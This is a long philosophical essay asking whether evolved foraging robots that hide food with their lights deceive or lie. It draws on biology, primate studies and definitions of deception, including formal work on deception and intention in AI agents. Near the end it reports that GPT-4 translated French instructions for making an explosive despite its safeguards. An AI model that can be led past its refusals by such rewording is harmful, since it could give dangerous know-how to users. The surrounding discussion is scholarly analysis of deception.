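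Birch's own definition requires that the sender exploit the receiver. This means that the receiver responds to the signal as it does only because that response is beneficial in a different situation, which the signal makes more probable. The ambiguous call does not exploit its receivers, because fleeing is beneficial whichever predator is there. A male firefly, however, descends to a predator only because descending to a female of his own species is beneficial. Birch therefore counts the mimicry as deceptive, which Fallis and Lewis at first did not.

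Birch also requires the sender's signal to be part of a strategy that selection has maintained at least partly because of how receivers respond in the actual situation. This excludes signals that mislead only as a by-product of something unrelated.

Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, reply to Birch by making their account stricter. They now treat deception as a kind of mimicry, in which a deceptive trait partially copies something else, its model. The trait's function is to cause the same representational state in the receiver as the model would, but with false content. A stick insect makes a bird represent a twig where there is none. Monarch and viceroy butterflies also resemble each other, but both taste unpleasant, so a bird that avoids them has learned something true, though not which butterfly it has seen. Artiga and Paternotte call this hiding the truth and no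 longer count it as deception. For the same reason, the single call for two predators is not deceptive.

The stricter account requires the receiver to have states that can be true or false. Artiga and Paternotte set a weak requirement for such states and leave open whether bacteria can meet it. On one theory they allow, an internal state represents something if the receiver has a mechanism whose function is to produce that state when the thing is present. In the robots, only the weights connect the camera to the tracks, so the best candidate for such a state is the command to the tracks. Selection favoured turning towards blue light because food tended to be there, and on a generous reading the command to turn represents food in that direction. The command would then be false when the blue light is away from the food.

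### People who mislead without meaning to

If deception depends on function, people might deceive without intending to. Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, argues that they often do. In one example, women in Renaissance Venice used an extract of the plant belladonna to widen their pupils. People's pupils widen when they look at someone they find sexually attractive. According to Krstić, wide pupils made the women look more beautiful because they gave a false impression of arousal. Nobody at the time knew this, so the women, who intended only to look attractive, could not have intended to give that impression.

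Krstić distinguishes a behaviour's function from its result, using a theory that defines the function as the most immediate effect for which selection favoured the behaviour. On this theory, the heart's function is to beat, and the circulation of blood is a result. The function of widening the pupils was to mislead, and looking attractive was the result.

In *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (2025), Krstić applies the same idea to people who deceive themselves. Suppose a man who is bad at his job convinces himself that he is good at it. If deception must be intentional, he has to believe that he is bad at the job while making himself believe the opposite, and he has to hide this intention from himself. These paradoxes disappear if self-deception requires only that he behave in a way whose function is to mislead, and that he be misled by it.

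Biased reasoning alone does not meet this condition, because Krstić excludes both mistakes and accidents. The philosopher J. L. Austin illustrated the difference with two donkeys in a field. If I shoot yours because I think it is mine, that is a mistake, but if I aim at mine and hit yours because mine moves as I fire, that is an accident. A man who misreads the evidence about his work because he wants to be good at it misleads himself by mistake.

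Krstić's account could even cover crayfish with large claws but little muscle, which sometimes escalate fights as if they didn't know they were weak. Their claws deceive rivals, and if the claws also mislead the crayfish themselves, this might be self-deception without any beliefs about beliefs.

Philosophers who think human deception requires intention can reasonably reply that an ordinary lie is often a new act with no history of selection. Artiga and Paternotte themselves say that such a lie gets its function from the speaker's intention, so in these cases the functional account still depends on the intention it was supposed to replace. Where there is no intention, Krstić has to show that the behaviour spread because it misled people. For belladonna, the evidence comes from modern research on attraction, and admirers may have liked wide pupils without forming any impression of what the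 women felt.

The functional account would face a problem even if the history were well documented. Suppose two people sell the same useless remedy with the same sales talk, which has spread among sellers because it fools buyers. One knows the remedy is useless, while the other believes in it and gives it to her own children. The talk has the same function in both cases, so on the functional account both sellers deceive their customers. Most people would say that only the first does, and that the second is as much a victim as the buyers. Krstić could answer that the second seller deceives without being to blame. But then whether a sincere person is a deceiver depends on a history she may know nothing about.

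This objection has less force for fireflies and robots, because they have no sincere intention that could conflict with the function of their behaviour. But it is a reason to be careful about inferring that a robot has anything in common with the seller who knows just because the robot's light has the function of misleading.

### What staying dark at the food is for

The etiological account supports a short argument about the robots that evolved to turn off their lights at the food:

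1. The function of an evolved behaviour is the effect for which selection favoured it.
2. In most of the experiments, the light itself neither earned nor lost points, so selection could favour or oppose it only because of how other robots responded.
3. When robots could see blue light, selection favoured those that stayed dark at the food. When they were blind to it, selection did not.
4. Staying dark at the food affects other robots by depriving them of a clue to where the food is.

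The function of staying dark at the food is therefore to keep other robots from learning the food's location. The main support for the third premise is the estimates of selection that Mitri and colleagues made in 2009 and their later control experiment with blind robots.

The argument requires only that selection favoured staying dark because of its effect on receivers. This is true whether the function is to keep other robots uninformed or, as one might object, to protect the robot's place at the food. Krstić would call keeping others uninformed the function, as the more immediate effect, and protecting the place its result. But the idea of the most immediate effect is hard to apply strictly, because the first effect of a dark robot is that another robot's camera registers less blue, before any robot fails to learn anything.

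Under the earlier version of the account, it was doubtful whether the dark robots misinformed anyone, and so whether they were deceptive. The 2023 version does not count hiding the truth as deception, so staying dark at the food is concealment, and only lighting up elsewhere could be deceptive.

### Lures or leftover light

A similar argument for the lights elsewhere would need evidence that selection favoured them because they drew competitors away, and neither Mitri and colleagues nor Floreano and colleagues published any. Selection may have favoured darkness at the food while exerting little pressure against light elsewhere. The remaining lights might then mislead other robots without that being their function, just as thumping is something the heart does but not its function.

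If selection ignored the light away from the food, robots there would still shine about half the time on average in generation 500, just as in generation 1. This "leftover" light would not literally have survived from the first generation. At the normal mutation rate, each bit of the genome mutates five times on average along any line of descent over 500 generations. Without selection, a bit's correlation with its starting value halves about every 34 generations and has almost disappeared by the end. But mutation replaces old random values with new ones, and random weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so the sum that controls the light is still above zero about as often as below it.

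In the 2009 experiment, light away from the food fell below this level. That counts against strong selection for luring but does not rule out weaker selection. Selection for darkness at the food could also have reduced light elsewhere, because the same weights affect both, while a weaker advantage from luring kept it from falling further. The published frequencies would look the same if luring gave no advantage and the shared weights had a smaller effect away from the food.

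Birch's definition leaves the same question open. The robots approached blue light because doing so had helped them when lights clustered around the food, and the experiment with random lights supports this. A robot's genome determines when it lights up, so its lighting is part of an inherited strategy. It is unknown whether selection maintained lighting away from the food partly because it attracted other robots, or whether the misleading effect is a by-product.

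### An experiment to tell them apart

Researchers could find out by having the simulator control each robot's light within, say, 50 cm of the food and letting the light evolve everywhere else. Mitri and colleagues did something similar in their random-light experiment of 2009, but they controlled the lights throughout the arena. In the new experiment, a gene that darkened robots at the food would have no advantage there, so selection for concealment could no longer reduce the light elsewhere.

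If the simulator kept every robot near the food dark, blue light would indicate that the food was somewhere else, so robots would evolve to avoid the light and no lure could work. If lights near the food were on half the time, at random, the crowd of robots there would still make blue light a sign of food. Robots in the random-light experiment evolved a clear attraction to blue under these conditions, so luring is most likely to work with this setting. A second version could keep the lights on 12% of the time, the level the robots evolved, to test whether luring is still an advantage once most robots hide the food.

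The researchers would run each version with robots that can see blue light and with robots that cannot, using at least the 20 replicates of the earlier experiments. Selection cannot act on the light among blind robots, so they should have it on about half the time when away from the food. If sighted robots evolve to shine there more often than blind ones, selection has favoured light that others can see, as the luring explanation predicts. If the two groups shine equally often, the light is leftover. Sighted robots might also shine less than blind ones, perhaps because a robot on its way to the food gains nothing by attracting followers.

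Sighted and blind robots may take different routes through the arena, which could change how often their lights are on. To control for this, the researchers could feed the same recorded sensor readings to the evolved controllers from both groups and count how often each turns on the light. They would have to set the blue readings to zero for both, because blind robots never receive any.

If sighted robots emitted more light than blind ones, that would still not prove that they lured competitors away from the food. Another treatment could make the food patch large enough for all ten robots to fit without pushing one another off. If the lights evolved to reduce competition, the difference in light between sighted and blind robots should then shrink or disappear.

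The test proposed in the last section, which turns off the lights of half the robots in evolved groups, would show whether luring is beneficial at a particular time. The new experiment would show whether that benefit had shaped how the robots evolved to use their lights. Luring might be the function of the lights for only part of a run, so the researchers should also correlate each robot's score with its light away from the food in every generation, as they did for light near the food.

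### Whose function is it?

This assumes that evolution in a simulator can give a robot's behaviour a function. One could object that the robots are tools, which get their functions from their makers. The researchers designed the whole set-up, including the scoring rule that determined which robots bred. On this view, the lights are part of an instrument for studying communication, and any function they have comes from the experimenters.

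But the experimenters rewarded feeding, and the scoring rule had no term for misleading a neighbour or shining in any particular place. A robot that stayed dark at the food scored better because of what other robots did. A designer's intention also doesn't explain the mismatch between lights and responses in 2007, which Floreano and colleagues found surprising. The theory of function that Krstić uses covers natural selection "or some comparable selection process", and breeding by score plausibly counts as one.

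The "fainting" goats that Krstić discusses are a useful contrast to the robots. These goats stiffen for ten to twenty seconds when startled, which does not protect them from predators. Farmers keep them because the goats freeze when they try to jump a fence. The breeders favour the behaviour itself, so its function depends directly on what they want. The robots would be more like the goats if the researchers had awarded a robot a point for every competitor its light led away from the food.

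Even if the researchers had hoped to see robots hide the food, that would not change the function of the robots' behaviour. A microbiologist may grow bacteria on an antibiotic to obtain resistant strains. If the bacteria evolve an enzyme that breaks down the drug, its function is still to break down the drug, even though the experiment's purpose is to study resistance.

The objection is right about the hardware, since the blue ring gets its function from the engineers, who put it on the robot so that other robots could detect it. But the engineers did not decide when the ring would light up. If that behaviour has a function, it comes from the effects that selection favoured.

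## Intentional deception and awareness

A behaviour can have the function of misleading others even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Many philosophers hold that deceiving someone requires trying to mislead them, and press reports saying the robots "learned to lie" suggest that the robots were trying to do so.

### What the traditional definition requires

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the philosopher James Edwin Mahon traditionally defines deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A deceiver must therefore have a goal about what someone else believes, represent that belief as false, and act because of both.

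The last requirement excludes lucky accidents. Suppose a baker knows her bakery is open but wants a rival to think it is shut. If she leans on the door and accidentally turns the sign to "closed", the rival may leave with the false belief she wanted him to have. But she hasn't deceived him, because neither her wish nor her knowledge caused her to turn the sign.

The definition also requires the victim to end up with a false belief. For Mahon, the victim can be anything capable of having beliefs, possibly including chimpanzees, dogs and infants. So the definition doesn't exclude robots for being machines, but it does exclude them if either the sender or the receiver has no beliefs.

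Philosophers have disputed most parts of this definition. In one of Mahon's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan allow that people can deceive inadvertently, as Steffi does. Thomas Carson says that such a speaker misleads but does not deceive.

Carson also considers how much the deceiver must know. In one example, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Michael has deceived her if a deceiver only has to lack the belief that the claim is true, but not if a deceiver has to believe that it is false. A robot without beliefs meets the weaker condition, because it doesn't believe that its signal is true. But Carson still requires a deceiver to cause the false belief intentionally.

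Chisholm and Feehan's definition, the broadest that Mahon discusses, does not require intention and counts preventing someone from acquiring a true belief as deception. Hiding the food would meet this definition if the searching robots could have beliefs. Mahon, like Fallis and Lewis, doubts that keeping people ignorant is deception.

### Three meanings of "awareness"

People who ask whether the robots were aware of what they were doing may have any of three things in mind.

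One question is whether a robot registers that its signal is false. This requires an internal state that tracks the relevant fact and affects the signal. The robots' food input is such a state. If blue light means "food", a robot that shines when its food input is 0 is sending a false signal. Its controller contains both the food input and the light output, but never compares them because the light output does not feed back into the network. Honest clones use the same food input to light up at the food, so having this input is not evidence of deceit.

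Another question is whether the robot represents another robot's mind, meaning that something in it stands for what the other robot perceives, wants or believes. The traditional definition of deception requires this, because the deceiver's goal concerns someone's belief.

The third is whether the robot has conscious experience. The traditional definition doesn't mention experience, and experience doesn't guarantee an understanding of other minds. A newborn presumably feels hunger without any idea of what its mother believes. Some philosophers argue that only beings capable of consciousness can have real beliefs, and if they are right, consciousness matters indirectly. The Lausanne experiments provide no evidence that the robots have experiences, and there is no agreed test for it. Whether the robots represent other minds is easier to investigate, because we can follow everything the controller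 computes.

### One cycle of the controller

This example uses the 2007 controller, but the weights and the readings in the table are invented. The weight from the food input to the light is −0.8, the weight from the input for red light ahead is 0.2, and the other eight inputs have no effect on the light. As before, the light is on when the weighted sum is above zero.

| Moment | Food input | Red light ahead | Weighted sum | Light |
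|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the open floor | 0 | 0.4 | 0.08 | on |
| On the grey paper | 1 | 0.6 | −0.68 | off |
| 1 second after leaving the paper | 0.36 | 0.4 | −0.21 | off |
| 3 seconds after leaving the paper | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.04 | on |

The food input fades by only 5% per 50-millisecond cycle, so the light stays off for about 2.25 seconds after the robot leaves the paper, until the 45th cycle.

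The robot's calculation includes nothing about other robots. The fading input is a trace of the robot's own contact with the paper, and the delay would be just as long if the robot were alone. Someone watching might still say that the robot advertises an empty patch of floor, goes dark to keep the food secret, and then waits until it is far enough away to shine again without revealing the food.

For something in the controller to represent a rival's belief, or whatever serves as a belief in a robot, it would have to vary with that belief. Two rivals could be in the same place with their lights on, though one was at the food three seconds ago and the other has never found it. A robot looking at either rival would receive the same ten readings, so its light would do the same thing whatever the controller's weights were.

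### Could a robot respond to an audience?

The four blue readings also feed into the light output, so a robot's light could depend on whether other robots are shining. Suppose the weights to the light are 0.5 for each blue reading, −0.8 for food and zero for everything else. When the robot sees no blue light, the sum is zero and its light stays off. If another robot shines nearby and produces a blue reading of 0.3, the sum is 0.15 and the light comes on. On the grey paper the sum would be −0.65, so the light would stay off. This robot would shine only away from the food and only when it saw another robot's light, as if it were luring an audience. (If every robot in the group had these weights, none would ever shine, because each would need to see another's light first.)

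But blue light doesn't reliably indicate which robots are watching. A rival with its light off can still see but adds nothing to the blue readings, and a blind robot with its light on produces the same readings as a sighted one.

Floreano and colleagues report no test of whether robots used their lights differently when they saw others shining. The later experiment with blind robots doesn't provide one, because it compared populations that had evolved with and without blue vision. To test for an audience effect, researchers could give the same controller the same readings twice, once with the blue values set to zero. If the network has no hidden layer, they could instead check the weight from a blue reading to the light, which shows whether seeing blue makes a robot more or less likely to shine.

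According to one anecdote, competing robots lit up behind the food, where others couldn't see them. These robots seem more sensitive to an audience, but a fixed habit of driving to the far side would look the same, and selection could favour it because the light would then attract fewer competitors. Going behind the food only when rivals were around would be stronger evidence of such sensitivity, but the anecdote doesn't include that detail.

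### The case for saying that robots have beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would object to this search for a belief in the weights. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argues that we can predict many systems by treating them as rational agents. We work out what a system ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. For example, we can predict a chess computer far more easily by asking what a good player would do than by tracing its circuits. If this strategy works reliably across many situations, Dennett holds, the system really has beliefs, and no deeper fact could show otherwise. He even allows that a thermostat has something like beliefs, though very few.

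Functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, supports a similar conclusion. The food input responds to food, makes the robot stay and turns off its light. A functionalist might call this a very simple belief that food is here. On this view, the robot could have a belief even though its controller only adds up numbers. Brains also work by some mechanism, and finding that mechanism doesn't show that people have no beliefs.

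Describing the robots in terms of beliefs also captures what they have in common, which a list of weights does not. Robots in different replicates had different genomes, yet most evolved to go dark at the food. "It wants to keep its place and believes that others follow blue light" describes all the robots that did so, and someone studying one controller at a time might miss the similarity.

We can also describe the robots' behavior without mentioning beliefs, by saying that darkness at the food keeps competitors away. Although a robot's weights and sensor readings together predict everything its light does, the fair question for Dennett is whether talking about beliefs gives us a shortcut for predicting the light that still works in new situations.

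Suppose we put the robot from the table among robots that evolved to avoid blue light. If it wanted the food to itself and could notice how the others moved, it would light up at the food to drive them away, but its weights keep its light off there. We could say that it mistakenly believes these robots also like blue and cannot learn otherwise, but we know to add this only because we have seen the weights. Or suppose we cover the red lamps on the food and poison. The robot's light now goes out on the open floor too, because its only positive input is gone. We could not have predicted this from its supposed wishes.

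Even if we grant the robot a simple belief about food, the traditional definition of deception requires more. Dennett distinguishes beliefs about the world from beliefs about beliefs, and a deceiver needs at least a goal or belief that is itself about beliefs. The robot's controller gives us no reason to attribute either to it.

Another response is to stop requiring the deceiver to have literal beliefs. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and do not require the AI system itself to have beliefs or goals. They are concerned with the risk to people, and a system that misleads someone may harm them whether or not it has beliefs or goals. But the definition drops the requirement that deception be intentional, so it does not show that machines can deceive intentionally.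 It also requires the victim to have beliefs, which is plausible for a person using a chatbot but not for another robot with 30 weights.

### What apes and monkeys might understand

Primate researchers have tried to distinguish fixed tricks from an understanding of other minds. In *Tactical deception in primates*, Whiten and Byrne (1988) asked 115 primatologists for examples and compiled 75 records. They define tactical deception as the occasional use of a normally honest act in a different context, where a familiar individual is likely to misinterpret it to the actor's advantage. In one case, a baboon fleeing from another stopped and scanned the horizon, as baboons do when they spot a predator. The pursuer looked too and did not resume the chase.

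The robots' lights don't fit this definition well. The baboon scanned the horizon honestly on other occasions and put the same act to a new use. A robot with fixed weights cannot adapt an honest use of its light in this way.

The primatologist Hans Kummer recorded another case, in which a female hamadryas baboon spent 20 minutes edging about two metres to a place behind a rock, where she groomed a young male. Adult males often don't tolerate such grooming. The group's leader could see her back, tail and the crown of her head, but not her hands or the young male, who sat bent over. Whiten and Byrne argue that she could not have been following a simple rule such as "move until I can't see the leader", because she adjusted her posture to what the leader could see.

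In *Thoughts about Thoughts*, a commentary on their article, Bennett (1988) accepts that such complex manoeuvring is evidence that an animal is pursuing an outcome. But the outcome may not involve anyone's mind. Many animals may understand a line of sight as a physical matter of distance and obstacles, so staying out of view may require no more insight into minds than staying downwind of prey. To show that the baboon thinks about what the leader knows, we would need behaviour that is harder to explain otherwise.

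Bennett also raises the prior question of whether the animal acts intentionally at all or has merely acquired a drill, in which a certain stimulus triggers a certain movement. A novel action succeeds only by luck if nothing in the animal's past connects it with its result, so novelty alone doesn't show intention. Better evidence is that the animal brings about the same result by many different movements, in response to many different clues. By this standard, the robots' darkness at the food is a drill. One input triggers one response, and if that response stops working, the controller has no other way to keep rivals from finding the food.

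Animals can also behave flexibly without our knowing what they intend. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, studied tufted capuchins that give false alarms near contested food. They call the alarms functionally deceptive but say this does not imply an intent to deceive. Listeners often ignore alarms during competition for food. But when the researchers played recorded false alarms without competition, listeners reacted as often as they did to alarms caused by predators. The monkeys therefore seem to take the situation into account. They may interpret the call differently around contested food, or they may ignore all signals there.

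A later survey, *Cognitive Evolution in Primates*, links the records that suggest an understanding of others' intentions to great apes, especially chimpanzees. It reports no deception among strepsirhines, the group that includes lemurs. Researchers still disagree about the apes. *Detecting Animal Deception* (2015) cites a series of studies by researchers who doubt that any animal has convincingly shown that it can represent another's mind.

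### A robot with a model of its opponent

Engineers can give a robot some of what the Lausanne robots lack. In *Acting Deceptively*, Wagner and Arkin (2011) programmed a robot to play hide-and-seek. It hid in one of three corridors and left a false trail for a seeker, which could search only one corridor. The hider's program modeled the seeker's possible actions, the value of each action to the seeker, and how evidence would change where the seeker expected to find the hider.

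The program first checks that the two robots' interests conflict and that the hider's success depends on what the seeker does. It then calculates what the seeker would have to expect to search the wrong corridor, predicts the effect of each available false signal, and chooses the one that comes closest to producing that expectation. For example, the model predicts that heat, sound and tracks in the right-hand corridor will together lead the seeker to assign a 93% probability to the hider being there and about 3.5% to each of the other corridors.

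In simulations, seekers had different combinations of heat, sound and vision sensors. The hider could ask up to three questions about the seeker's sensors, and the seeker answered honestly. The hider escaped in 78% of runs when it asked nothing and in 95% when it asked all three questions. Even a perfect deceiver would escape only about 96% of the time if all eight combinations of sensors are equally common, because one seeker in eight would have no sensors and would find the hider by luck a third of the time.

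Wagner and Arkin also tested physical robots. The hider knocked over coloured markers as if it were heading for one corridor, then turned into another. It escaped in 15 of 20 trials, but if the seeker had searched at random, the hider would have escaped at least that often about 30% of the time. However, all five failures came from the seven trials in which the hider knocked over the wrong markers. In the other 13 trials it escaped every time, which would happen by chance only about once in 200 experiments.

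The hide-and-seek robot comes much closer to the traditional definition than the evolved robots. Its program represents the seeker's expectations, and it chooses a signal because of the false expectation that the signal should produce. If it learns that the seeker can't hear, it can switch from sound to tracks without generations of selection. However, its model covers little more than three corridors, and the researchers gave it the goal and the list of possible false signals, so one could reasonably say that the intention to deceive was theirs. Wagner and Arkin don't need to settle this, because they use a biological definition that includes unintentional deception. They cite the 2007 experiment as evidence that deception can occur with little or no planning.

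### Testing intention by guaranteeing the outcome

A formal definition of deception may let us test for intention without knowing what is inside a machine. Francis Rhys Ward and three colleagues proposed one for artificial agents in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund restate it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023). A sender deceives a target about a claim if the sender intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the claim, and the sender does not believe it. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim is false.

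They illustrate this with a game in which a sender is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. The target can't see which, and wants to attack only a weak sender. The sender gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack and 1 point for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. The target attacks only senders that retreat, so a weak sender gets 2 points for defending and 1 for retreating, and it defends. The target then doesn't attack, just as if it had seen that the sender was strong, so it falsely believes that the sender is strong. If the target were certain not to attack, the weak sender would retreat and get 3 points, which shows that it defends in order to prevent an attack.

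The definition is weaker than the traditional one in two ways. The sender only has to intend the target to make a certain decision, not to hold a certain belief. It also only has to lack the belief that its claim is true, as in Carson's weaker version. This sender defends whether it is strong or weak, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about its own strength, but it still counts as a deceiver.

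*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) developed the account of intention further. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he wouldn't start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

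They apply the same reasoning to a program that learned a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program still continued to the end, so it had not been going there to get the coin. Programs that had trained with coins in many places did change course.

We can apply this test to the evolved robots by making sure that no rival will follow a light to the food, for example by surrounding a robot with others that can't see blue. The robot would still turn off its light, because its weights are fixed. So by this test, it doesn't turn off its light in order to keep rivals away.

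Evolution does respond to the change, since selection did not favour darkness at the food in the populations of blind robots. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition may attribute intentions to a very broad range of adaptive systems, and say that it is more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent. If we applied it to the whole process of selection, we could say that evolution "intended" to hide the food, but this would only be another way of saying that the function of the darkness is to hide the food.

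The test can also give the wrong result if the change affects more than the outcome. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added, in English, that they already knew how to make it, the model refused. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence also named the explosive, which may have made the model recognise the danger or give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, removing a robot's rivals would also remove their lights from its camera's view, so a change in its behaviour need not mean that it had been trying to mislead them.

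### What would be evidence of intention

A robot that pursued the same result by different means would be better evidence of intent. If its light broke, it might block a rival's view of the food or lead the rival away. Among robots that avoid blue, it might start lighting up near the food to keep them away, without any further evolution. It might also stop hiding the food once the patch had room for everyone.

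A robot that hid the food only from rivals with a clear view would be responding to what they could see, but Bennett's point about lines of sight would still apply. A stronger test would use two rivals with the same current view, one of which had already seen where the food was. Hiding the food from that rival would be pointless. A robot that had watched both rivals earlier might now hide the food only from the one that hadn't seen it. If it did this in many different arrangements and without special training, its behaviour would be much harder to explain unless it represented what each rival knew. The Lausanne robots could not do this, because their only memory is of their own contact with food and poison.

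## Lying: does a blue light say anything?

If a robot kept track of which rivals had seen the food and hid it only from those that hadn't, there would be good reason to think it was hiding the food intentionally. It still wouldn't be lying, because it wouldn't have said anything.

### What a lie requires

On the traditional definition, which Mahon sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it is false, and intends the other person to believe it.

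Making a statement takes conventional signs. The word "WOMEN" on a restroom door is one. A passer-by could learn the same thing by seeing women go in and out, but that isn't a conventional sign. People can lie with smoke signals, Morse code or semaphore flags, whose meanings are conventional, but not with a fake limp. So the chimpanzee that limped only in front of his rival may have deceived the rival but didn't lie. The hide-and-seek robot that knocked over markers to leave a false trail didn't lie either.

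A true statement can be used to deceive. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Mary is trying to deceive John without lying to him.

A lie can also fail to deceive. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner lied even though his statement was true.

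Staying silent is lying only if people have agreed what the silence means. A Californian court convicted a prospective juror of perjury for not raising his hand in response to questions, because in that setting an unraised hand meant "no". The robots that stayed dark at the food could have lied in this way only if darkness had come to mean "no food here", but their rivals' controllers did not respond to darkness.

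Many philosophers now think a person can lie without intending to deceive. A witness who is afraid of the defendant may give false testimony without wanting or expecting anyone to believe it. Carson counts this as a lie because the witness guarantees the truth of the testimony. Critics reply that a statement made under threat carries no such guarantee, or that the witness does intend to deceive.

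Dropping this requirement doesn't make the robots liars. Roy Sorensen defines lying as simply asserting what one doesn't believe. If a machine without beliefs could assert things, every assertion it made would be a lie, and even the honest clones that lit up at the food would be liars. The definition makes sense only for speakers that could have believed what they said.

The broadest definition Mahon mentions, from a 2004 book by Smith, counts any behaviour as lying if its function is to give others false information or deprive them of true information. By this definition, the robots that hid the food were lying, but a stick insect that looks like a twig is lying too. Smith's definition better describes functional deception, including concealment.

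The traditional definition also rules out lying to anything one believes is not a person, and Mahon's examples include goldfish, dogs and robots. Some philosophers reject this condition, but there are more basic obstacles to calling the robots' lights lies.

### When a light can be false

A light can have content. In Paul Revere's lantern code, one lantern meant that the British were coming by land, and two meant by sea. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, describe how David Lewis used simple cases like this in *Convention* (1969) to defend the idea that meaning can rest on convention. The lanterns had a meaning because the sender's way of hanging them matched the watchers' way of responding. The reverse code would have worked just as well. Under the actual code, two lanterns would have been false if the British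 were coming by land.

Lewis assumed that senders and receivers choose their code rationally. Skyrms later showed that natural selection or simple learning can produce a code without any choice. The food and poison codes of the clone colonies are much like Revere's. Either could evolve, and each worked because the response fitted the signal.

But a signal needs more than a correlation to be false. If 70% of lights are at the food, a light indicates a 70% chance of food, and this remains correct even when that particular light is somewhere else. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, call this informational content and define a second kind, functional content, which can be false.

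A signal has functional content only if selection keeps the system at an equilibrium and receivers respond to the signal differently from at least one other signal. Each side's baseline is its average payoff if the receiver ignores all signals and always does whatever works best overall. The signal's content is the state or states in which senders use it and both sides do better than their baselines.

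Shea and colleagues apply this to males that display to females. A female's payoff is 2 for mating with a high-quality male, 0 for mating with a low-quality one and 1 for refusing. A male's payoff is 2 if he mates and 1 if he doesn't, but displaying reduces it by 0.25 for a high-quality male and 0.5 for a low-quality one. At one equilibrium, all the high-quality males and some of the low-quality males display, and females accept half of the males that display.

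Half of the displays then come from low-quality males. Without displays, the female would do best to refuse everyone, and she and the male would each get 1. When a displaying male is of high quality, she averages 1.5 and he averages 1.25 after the deduction for displaying. When he is of low quality, she averages only 0.5. Both do better than 1 only when the male is of high quality, so the display means that he is of high quality, and half of all displays are false.

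Functional content also separates false signals from unhelpful ones. In the game with three types of female, terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal, and males respond by going to the beach. Each female then gets a payoff of 10 and each male 8, compared with baselines of 4 and 6.67. The payoffs are the same for both types of female, so the signal means "terrestrial or amphibious", which is true whenever a female sends it. The male would benefit from knowing more, but Shea and colleagues agree with Fallis and Lewis that the female has only withheld information.

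The clone colonies' food code does well on this test. Populations that used it scored well above clones without lights, and none of them abandoned it late in the runs. A light at the food helps the robots that follow it and, because they are clones of the sender, the sender's genome too. The light therefore means something like "food here", and a light away from food is false.

It is less clear whether the poison code has functional content. Robots reliably avoided the light, but the code's users scored no better than clones without lights. Shea and colleagues meet a similar problem in the Sir Philip Sidney game, where both players can end up worse off than if they had never signalled. They suggest comparing such an equilibrium with nearby arrangements instead. For the robots, this might mean switching off the lights in an evolved poison-signalling colony. If its score fell, the colony was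 relying on the lights, and it would be reasonable to say that the lights meant "poison".

The unrelated robots in the 2007 experiment had no settled code. Floreano and colleagues found that attraction to blue light was still declining late in the runs, which suggests that the populations had not reached an equilibrium, and the lights lowered scores. It is also hard to find a state in which both sender and receiver would gain. A light at the food helps the robot that follows it but attracts a competitor to the sender, while a light elsewhere may help the sender but doesn't help the follower. Shea and colleagues discuss a game with the same structure, where a signal benefits the sender in one state and the receiver in another, and leave open whether the signal has any content that the two share.

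On this account, the unrelated robots' lights could mislead other robots, but they were not false, because they had no agreed or evolved meaning. *Propositional content in signalling systems* does allow for false signals away from equilibrium, but it takes a signal's meaning from the nearest code, and it is unclear which code was nearest.

Even in the food-signalling colonies, it is doubtful that the light makes a statement. "Food here" and "come here" describe it equally well, since the other robots respond to it in only one way. Only "food here" is a statement, and nobody can lie by giving a command. Shea and colleagues don't claim that functional content captures everything words mean, and describe it as perhaps a precursor of meaning in language.

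### A robot in the wrong colony

Suppose we grant that the light means "food here". The strongest case for saying that a robot lies would then come from an experiment nobody has run, in which a robot that evolved among unrelated competitors replaces one of the ten clones in a food-signalling colony. This robot keeps its light on everywhere except at the food.

The newcomer crosses the open floor with its light on. A searching clone turns towards it, reaches the food three seconds later than it otherwise would have, and loses 60 points. The newcomer's light is false by the colony's code, though it was not false in the newcomer's own group, which had no code. Nothing about the newcomer has changed, so whether its light is false depends on the history of the robots around it.

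One could object that the newcomer isn't using the colony's code. Suppose a visitor taps his nose out of habit in a village where this means that the last bus has gone. People who see him may start walking home, but he hasn't told them anything. We can avoid this objection by taking a robot from the colony and altering the weights that control its light, so that it shines everywhere except at the food. This robot's ancestors evolved with the code, so its false light looks much more like a misuse of the code.

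The altered robot's signal still lacks several things a lie requires. On Chisholm and Feehan's account, quoted by Mahon, making a statement requires a speaker to believe that an expression has a standard use in some language and to intend the hearer to recognise that use. The robot does neither, so its false signal is not a statement. It also has no beliefs, so it can't disbelieve what its light means, and it doesn't intend anyone to believe anything.

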